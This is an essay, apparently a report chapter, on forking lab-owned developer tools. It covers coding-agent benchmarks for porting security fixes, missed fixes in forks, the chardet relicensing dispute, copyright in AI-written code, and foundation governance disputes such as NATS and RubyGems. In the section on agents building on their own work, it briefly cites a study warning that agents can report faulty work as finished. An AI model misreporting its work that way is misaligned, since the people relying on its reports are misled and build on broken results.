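A fork that relies on a coding agent may also depend on the lab its maintainers wanted to leave. A lab can cut off a customer at short notice, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. Maintainers can reduce this risk by using several models, including open-weight ones. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) tested agents on porting 202 security fixes to older versions of Python, Java and JavaScript packages. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, solved 66% of the tasks, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62% for GPT-5. For this kind of work, losing access to one lab's model would be inconvenient but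 wouldn't end the fork.

### How well agents port and maintain code

BackportBench gave an agent both versions of the code and the original fix, and the agent's port of the fix had to pass the project's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 91% of the Python tasks but only 46% of the Java ones and 43% of the JavaScript ones. Part of the difficulty was finding the right place to make a change. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the files that needed editing, its Java score rose from 45% to 63%, although it then had no tools for exploring the code.

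These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek Flash could update old Linux drivers after other parts of Linux had changed. Drivers are the programs that let Linux control hardware.

When the old driver no longer compiled, 33% to 41% of the models' patches strictly matched what Linux's developers had written. These figures understate the models' success because a task often has more than one good solution. The researchers reviewed DeepSeek's other patches that compiled and accepted most of them, bringing its total to 92 of 134 tasks, or 69%.

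When the old driver still compiled, all three models matched the developers only about 3% of the time. Even counting the patches that reviewers accepted, DeepSeek's total was 16 of 182, or 9%. It often made no change because it had no sign that one was needed.

A fork's maintainers have an easier task, since they can show the agent upstream's fix. But many security holes are in code that compiles and runs without errors, so maintainers can't rely on error messages to find the fixes their fork lacks. The study may also understate what today's agents can do. It ran DeepSeek with reasoning switched off and GPT on a low setting, and didn't include Fable.

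The text editor Neovim was forked from Vim and has developed separately for years. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting*, report that over half of the Vim fixes that reached Neovim took more than six months to get there. A common problem is that a fix calls a function that Neovim has renamed or replaced. Their tool reads the compiler's errors, finds code in both editors that does the same job, and gives that code to a model as examples. It repaired 52 of 64 badly ported fixes, while the same model repaired 26 without the examples. A fork can therefore get much better results from an ordinary model if somebody builds good tools around it.

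Agents do worse when they keep building on their own work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' pass rate fell from 80% to 38% over 98 successive stages of development. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) warns that agents can report faulty work as finished and then build on it. A fork that only copies upstream's fixes avoids much of this problem, because people or better-funded agents have already tested the design. It would lose that protection if it had to write its own fixes, for example if OpenAI abandoned uv.

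### Security fixes that forks miss

Once a project publishes a security fix, anyone can read it and work out what the flaw was. Attackers can then look for forks that still have it.

*Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) traced known vulnerabilities through a huge archive of public code and found 1.7 million forks whose latest version seemed to lack a fix. Nearly all of these are personal copies that few people use. Narrowing the search to popular forks and serious vulnerabilities left 195 cases to check by hand, and the fix was missing in 135 of them. Two forks accounted for more than half of the 195 cases, and the study didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the vulnerabilities.

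The researchers notified the maintainers and received 13 replies, which confirmed nine of the vulnerabilities. The team behind Sony's version of Linux for its phones fixed its copy within days. Most of the others who replied said they lacked the people to do the same. Vulnerability databases usually track only the original project and a few well-known forks, so the users of a small fork may never get a warning.

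Even active forks can fall behind. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,820 active forks and found 414 that had copied upstream's changes more than 1,000 times but still took over ten days on average to adopt one. They also reviewed 153 cases in which one project in a family of forks seemed to lack a security fix that another had, and confirmed 83 of them.

One of their examples involves Astral. In 2025, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a family of Rust libraries that unpack archive files. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, no longer had a maintainer, and its users had not been clearly told. They had to move to another fork, which Astral maintained. Astral's users therefore benefited from a fork that a company paid people to maintain, and they might one day need the same kind of protection against Astral's new owner.

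The workload is growing quickly. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, the French news site Clubic reported in November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4% of these vulnerabilities, but a maintainer can't know in advance which ones.

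At the 63% success rate in the earlier example, an engineer using an agent would spend about 1.6 hours on each fix. Twenty security fixes a month would take four days, compared with seven and a half by hand. A volunteer who worked on the fork one day a week could just keep up, but would have no time for other work on it, and someone would have to cover holidays. A small fork may therefore be safe to use only if its maintainers use agents, but the number of vulnerabilities could soon grow enough to use up the time saved.

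### Rewriting chardet to change its licence

People who dislike a tool's licence can also have an agent write a new program that does the same job. In March 2026 this caused a dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses which character set a text uses.

Mark Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 as a version of code from Mozilla and published it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard has made every release since 2012. According to ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, he had wanted since at least 2014 to get chardet into Python's standard library, but the LGPL prevented this. He used Claude Code to write a replacement and released it as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. It kept the same name and commands, so existing programs could use it without changes.

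Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to relicense the project. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so anyone may write a new program with the same features. To do this safely, companies often use a "clean room", in which one team describes what the old program does and another, which has never seen its code, writes the new one. Blanchard had worked on the old code for over a decade, and Claude had probably seen it in training, so the rewrite wasn't done in a clean room in the usual sense.

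A clean room, however, is only a way to prove that nobody copied. Blanchard ran a plagiarism checker, which found an average similarity of 0.04% between the old and new code. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to stay under that licence, because nobody had identified any surviving protected material in it (Willison (2026)). Fontana's seems the stronger legal position, though no court appears to have tested it.

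Blanchard's use of the old name is harder to defend. ShiftMag argued that he should have released the rewrite as a fork with a new name, so that users could choose. Instead, other developers had to deal with the dispute when they updated. Feldroy (2026), in *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, describes wanting to try the faster version in a project that depended on chardet, but having to consider the licence first.

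The case weakens one protection copyleft gives users, that an owner without contributor agreements can't easily relicense outsiders' code. Willison thinks coding agents can now do a version of a clean-room rewrite in hours. If courts accept such rewrites, an owner could replace the outsiders' code for less than it would cost to find every outside contributor.

Coding agents give users the same power over owners, because users can rewrite a tool themselves. Cottontail, Blackboard's replacement for Bun, shows that one developer can now replace a large tool. A rewrite could also replace a closed product or a hosted service, which nobody can fork. But its developers need good tests, and they have to maintain it without upstream's fixes.

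### Who owns code that an AI wrote

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts doesn't by itself make someone the author of what a model produces. People can still hold copyright in the parts they write or edit themselves, and sometimes in the way they select and arrange the rest. It is unclear how much copyright protects a large program that an engineer steered but mostly didn't write.

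Whether anyone owns the new code may depend on how closely it follows the old code. People wrote most of Bun's Zig version, and the Rust version deliberately keeps its structure, so their rights probably extend to much of the Rust code. If chardet 7 owes nothing to the old code, and Claude wrote nearly all of it, there may be little for anyone to own. In that case, Blanchard wouldn't be bound by Pilgrim's licence, but he would also have a weaker claim to license the new code himself.

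This uncertainty matters little to users of uv or Bun while both remain under permissive licences, which let people copy the code anyway. But it could matter a great deal to an owner that wanted to restrict the tools, because a source-available licence relies mainly on copyright to stop competitors from using published code. If agents had written most of a new version, its owner might be unable to enforce such a licence against a fork that copied it, and would then have to keep the code secret to prevent copying.

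Copyleft licenses might also fail to protect code that agents write for a fork. If agents wrote the improvements in Redict, for example, Redis or anyone else might be free to put them in a closed product despite the LGPL.

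## What does putting a project in a foundation actually constrain?

A company that owns a tool also controls its name, code repository and download channels, and a fork has to replace all three. The owner can hand them to a foundation, a non-profit that holds them for everyone who works on the project. HashiCorp relicensed Terraform with a single announcement, but no company can do that alone to OpenTofu or Valkey because the Linux Foundation hosts them. A foundation has little control over who writes the code or who pays them, however, and it can also cause harm.

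### What a foundation holds

A project that joins a foundation usually transfers its trademark, its web domain and top-level control of its GitHub accounts, under rules set by the foundation's charter. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), for example, is the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts OpenTofu and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. Its charter requires every project that joins to have "ownership of its trademark and logo assets transferred to the Linux Foundation", as the CNCF quoted it in *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025).

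Ownership matters because a company that only lent its name to a project could withdraw it later. The clause doesn't cover copyright, so contributors keep the rights to their code. The charter also makes Apache 2.0 the normal licence for CNCF projects, and any exception needs the governing board's approval, so the company that donated a project can't change the licence of the official version by itself.

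Large foundations usually have two main bodies. Companies that pay the highest fees get seats on the governing board, which controls the foundation's budget and legal affairs. A technical committee decides which projects to accept and checks on their health. Each project's own maintainers, not these bodies, normally decide which changes go into its code. A company can therefore control a project almost completely by employing its maintainers, even without a board seat, but paying for a seat doesn't let it insist that a project accept its changes.

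If OpenAI gave uv to a foundation on the CNCF's terms, it could later copy the code, add features and sell a closed version, but only under another name. People who typed `pip install uv` would still get the open version, as long as the foundation controlled the entry in Python's package registry. If OpenAI tried to lock out the other maintainers, the foundation could restore their access.

OpenAI could still move Astral's engineers to Codex or stop paying for uv. It could also keep so many engineers on the project that outsiders lost every disagreement. The official uv would stay open source in all three cases, but in the first two it might have no maintainers.

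### Synadia's attempt to take back NATS

NATS is a program that passes messages between the parts of a large system. Derek Collison created it, and Synadia, the company he founded, donated it to the CNCF in 2018. In April 2025 Synadia told the CNCF that it wanted to withdraw NATS and put it under the Business Source License, the source-available licence HashiCorp had chosen for Terraform. Synadia also asked for the nats.io domain and the project's GitHub organisation.

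NATS is under Apache 2.0, so Synadia could have published its next version under new terms and a new name without anyone's permission. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, had done much the same with Cortex, a CNCF project, releasing its fork as Mimir. The CNCF kept the original Cortex going. But Synadia wanted the NATS name, website and repository, where existing users look for new versions.

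Synadia had a claim to the name because the charter's main rule had gone unenforced for seven years. By the CNCF's account, Synadia had already applied to register the NATS trademarks when it donated the project, and Collison promised in writing to transfer them. Then Major League Baseball objected, because fans call the Washington Nationals the "Nats". The CNCF paid for lawyers and rejected a settlement that would have limited how the community could use the name. It then told Synadia it could either rename the open-source project and keep "NATS" for its own business, or settle with the league and hand over the trademarks. Synadia chose the second option, and the CNCF later paid it $10,000 towards its registration costs, but Synadia never transferred the trademarks.

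The CNCF made the dispute public on 24 April. It asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations and refused to give up the domain or the GitHub organisation. The next day Collison (2025) disagreed with parts of the CNCF's account in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* but didn't pursue the dispute. Within a week Synadia had agreed to assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation. CNCF (2025) announced that it would keep the domain and the repositories, that NATS would stay under Apache 2.0, and that Synadia would continue contributing. Synadia may still build a closed product from the code if it uses another name.

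The foundation got what it wanted, but nobody has ruled on the argument by Synadia's lawyers that the CNCF's governance documents were "too vague" to apply to NATS. Collison said in Runtime's *How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage might have backfired* that he backed down because "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness is not worth it". A company that cared less about its reputation might have fought for longer.

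The CNCF also needed Synadia to stay. Maintainers connected to the company had apparently held a private vote to leave the foundation, and the CNCF responded by appealing for new maintainers. More than 700 other organisations had contributed to NATS, but many may have made only a few changes. If Synadia had left, the CNCF could have kept the name but few of the people who knew the code. The CNCF's spending on NATS had included just over $90,000 for two security audits in seven years, enough to pay one engineer for about four months at the $250,000 a year used for the uv fork.

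### How Ruby Central removed the RubyGems maintainers

Ruby programmers install packages with two programs, RubyGems and Bundler, from a registry called RubyGems.org. Ruby Central, a non-profit founded in 2001 to run conferences, pays for the registry. In September 2025, Ruby Central took control of the GitHub accounts that held all three projects, and six longtime maintainers lost access or quit.

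Ruby Central had a good claim to the RubyGems.org registry but a much weaker one to the RubyGems and Bundler programs. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, traced Ruby Central's role to a merger with Ruby Together, a non-profit that had paid for maintenance work. The merger agreement let Ruby Central decide whether to continue that funding but didn't transfer control of either program. Brockmeier found no sign that the maintainers had ever agreed to hand it over.

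The *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) is the fullest account from Ruby Central's side and reconstructs the events from GitHub's access logs. It was written by Richard Schneeman, who writes as schneems and joined Ruby Central's open-source committee a month after the removals. Two engineers, André Arko and Samuel Giddins, were leaving their paid roles but expected to remain maintainers. Ruby Central wanted to end their access to the live registry, which depended on the same GitHub accounts as the code. Its director of open source, Marty Haught, didn't control those accounts, so he turned to Hiroshi Shibata, a maintainer who did.

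On 10 September Shibata gave Haught top-level control and took it away from Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde. Emde responded by proposing written rules that would require a vote to remove an active maintainer. Ruby Central restored everyone's access on 16 September. Two days later its board decided to remove Arko and Giddins from the registry and to temporarily stop them from changing the code. Haught then removed four people from the top-level account, not knowing that this would also expel them from every repository. He couldn't reverse this on his own, because each person had to accept a new invitation. One of them, David Rodríguez, who had contributed more to Bundler than anyone else, declined to return.

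Schneems calls these expulsions a mistake, but does not say the same of the decision to cut off the two departing engineers. The motive is disputed. Ruby Central cited the risk of attacks through compromised accounts. It was also uneasy about Arko, who had offered free emergency cover in exchange for the registry's access logs and was building a rival tool, rv, modelled on uv. Arko says he wanted only company-level data, with no information about individuals.

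The removed maintainers suspect that Shopify, a sponsor, was behind their removal. Ruby Central had lost a $250,000 pledge from Sidekiq, a software company, and a member of its board wrote that it had faced a deadline to tighten its controls or lose funding. Brockmeier also quotes a former Shopify employee whose ex-colleagues told him the company had made no such threat. Ruby Central wrote in *Our Stewardship* that its decisions were "not contingent on funding". Whether or not a sponsor pressed it to act, Ruby Central was short of money and used its control of the accounts before anyone had agreed on rules for that control.

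In October 2025 Ruby Central transferred the code of both programs to the team that develops the Ruby language. Three of the removed maintainers told Brockmeier that nobody had consulted them. The group started a rival registry, gem.coop, which copies every package from RubyGems.org and lets people publish their own under separate names. It is the closest thing to a fork in this case, but it still depends on RubyGems.org for most of its packages.

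Masiero reports in *Ruby Central* that the non-profit of that name had money trouble from the start of 2026 and parted with its managing director. In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) says that nine of its ten open-source contributors were gone by July and that it was still threatening to sue him. Arko is a party to the dispute, so his account needs some caution. He also points out that Ruby Central's directors choose their own successors, whereas members of the Python Software Foundation elect its board.

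Ordinary Ruby programmers seem to have lost much less. Shibata (2026), in *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1*, announced a version in November that can store passwords more safely and skip packages published in the last few days, when malicious ones are most likely to be undetected. Nobody can know what the removed maintainers would have built instead.

A foundation that held uv's accounts would have the same technical power that Ruby Central used. Whether it could misuse that power would depend on its written rules for removing maintainers and on who picks its directors, and non-profit status doesn't guarantee that either would prevent misuse.

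### Whether outsiders join

A project with maintainers from several companies is safer if one of those companies leaves. Foster found that the forks of relicensed projects had a wider mix of contributors than the originals, especially when a neutral foundation hosted the fork from the start.

OpenSearch should be the best test of a foundation's effect, because Amazon owned it before giving it to the Linux Foundation in 2024. But Foster's data stop at the transfer, so they give only a baseline. Outsiders' share of regular contributors fell from 22% in OpenSearch's first year to 13% in its last year under Amazon, because Amazon's own team grew faster.

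More than half of the early regular contributors to the other two forks, OpenTofu and Valkey, worked for someone other than the leading company, a far larger share than at OpenSearch. Their foundations may have helped, but both forks also began as alliances of companies that chose a foundation because none of them wanted a rival to own the project. The alliances probably explain more of the difference than the foundations do. A lab that gave away a tool it had developed alone would be in Amazon's position, without such an alliance.

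A later comparison of OpenSearch would also have to account for the trend before the transfer. Amazon's share of the added lines was already falling while it owned the project, so a further fall might not be due to the transfer.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that give instructions to coding agents. The payments company Block contributed its open-source agent, goose.

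By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects. Four of them joined that month, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*:

- Open Responses, from OpenAI, is a common template for the connections that programs use to reach AI models.
- Agent Skills, from Anthropic, is a format for packaging instructions, examples and scripts that help an agent do a task.
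- OpenEnv, from Hugging Face, makes it easier to switch between the systems that run AI training environments.
- OpenSandbox, from Alibaba, manages the isolated environments where agents work.

The Agentic AI Foundation has grown quickly, from 146 members in February 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*) to 190 in a later count (TechIntelPro, *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*). Its board chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services. According to the foundation's list of fees and benefits, a member's influence depends mostly on what it pays.

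| Membership | Fee for companies already in the Linux Foundation | Governing board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | One seat each | One representative each |
| Gold | $200,000 | Shared seats, filled by election | No reserved place |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | No guaranteed seat | No reserved place |
| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote | No reserved place |

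Only representatives of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight Platinum members sit on its Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Those eight companies also sit on the governing board, alongside members that the Gold companies elect. The committee meets every two weeks. Anyone may watch, and the foundation records the meetings.

At the launch, the eight companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If each has one vote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't form a majority on their own, and they seem unlikely to agree on much that would favour one of them. That protects MCP from a takeover by any single lab. But the arrangement gives no say to individual programmers, who can't buy a seat and whose interests may differ from those of all eight companies.

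Membership fees could pay for some maintenance. The eight Platinum members owe $2.8 million a year, and the 18 Gold members that joined in February owe another $3.6 million. Together, these fees would pay for about 25 engineers at $250,000 each, but the foundation also has to pay for staff, events and legal work. The benefits it advertises to members are mostly seats, publicity and meetings.

Employers probably still pay most of the people who write the code. David Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer who co-created MCP, said in October that Anthropic would keep investing in open-source tools for agents. The foundation has 190 members, but a company can join without assigning an engineer, so membership is a poor guide to how widely the work is shared. Counting who employs the regular contributors, as Foster did, would be a much better test of what would happen to MCP if Anthropic lost interest.

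### The OpenClaw Foundation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users run on their own computers. When OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February 2026, Sam Altman promised that the project would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support (quoted in Mijares Torres 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenClaw's own foundation was running by that summer. It has 501(c)(3) tax status, as American charities do, and has promised to keep OpenClaw under the MIT licence.

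Unlike the AAIF, the OpenClaw Foundation employs engineers. OpenClaw's launch post lists ten full-time staff, six of them in engineering. That is about the size of the smaller team costed earlier for a uv fork. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and OpenAI is another major donor. Red Hat and Tencent employees are also among the maintainers. In September, Watt (2026) announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* that Red Hat would sponsor the foundation too. If OpenAI stopped paying, the project would still have money and people.

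OpenAI's main influence is through Steinberger. The launch post, which he co-signed, says that he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads Claw Labs, a team at OpenAI that works on improving OpenClaw. He may well be even-handed, and has said that OpenAI hired him, not the project. But if OpenAI wanted something from OpenClaw that suited its own models, the person deciding would be its employee.

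The post also leaves out who owns the trademark and the domain, both of which mattered in the NATS dispute. The foundation aims to be neutral ground for every lab, but its success depends partly on the labs. When Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its Claude subscriptions in April, users had to pay more, and no charter could have prevented that.

### What the labs have kept

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly given away formats. A format is worth little unless other companies adopt it, and they hesitate to adopt one that a rival could change at will. Putting it in a foundation removes that worry, so the donor benefits too. OpenAI modelled Open Responses on its own API, so rivals who adopt it make it easier for their customers to move their programs to OpenAI.

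The same donation helps people who want to leave. A fork of a coding agent can't copy a lab's models, but if several labs supported Open Responses, the fork's users could change models without rewriting much code. The foundation can't require labs to support Open Responses.

There is no public sign that Anthropic has offered Bun to a foundation, or that OpenAI has offered uv, Ruff or ty. Bun already has users, so Anthropic has less to gain from reassuring them. Anthropic would also lose some freedom by moving Bun to a foundation. A foundation with several active companies might have asked for a longer discussion before the Bun team replaced half a million lines of code in 11 days.

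Anthropic could probably have gone ahead with the rewrite even if it had transferred Bun to a foundation. If its employees had still been most of Bun's maintainers, they would have made the decision themselves, and the CNCF's trademark clause would not have stopped them. The table compares the labs' current position with their position after a transfer on terms like the CNCF's.

| What the lab might do | Now | After a transfer |
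|---|---|---|
| Release the next version as closed software | It can, under the same name | It would need a new name |
| Remove outside maintainers | It can | The foundation could restore them, and could also remove people itself |
| Redesign the tool | It can | It still could, while it employed most of the maintainers |
| Build a closed product from the open code | It can | It can, under a new name |
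| Move its engineers to other work | It can | It can |
| Neglect the tool but keep the name | It can | The foundation could appoint new maintainers |

The protection in the last row would probably help users of uv and Bun most, because neglect is more likely to harm them than a new licence. To rescue a neglected uv, people would have to start a fork under another name and persuade users to switch. A foundation could appoint new maintainers to the existing project, and users would get their work in the next ordinary update. The foundation would still have to find those maintainers, and they would need time to learn the code if the previous ones had left abruptly.

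For this to work, the transfer would have to include everything users' computers rely on. For uv, that means the trademark, the GitHub repository, the entry in the Python package registry, the web address in the installation instructions, and the project that builds the copies of Python uv downloads. For Bun, it includes the server behind `bun upgrade`. Anyone can look up a trademark's owner in the public register, and NATS is a good reason to do so instead of relying on the announcement.

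A lab that means to keep its promises would give up fairly little by moving a project to a foundation. Anthropic has already said that Bun will stay under the MIT licence, and it could keep employing the whole team after a transfer. But new management or a new owner could no longer reverse that promise.
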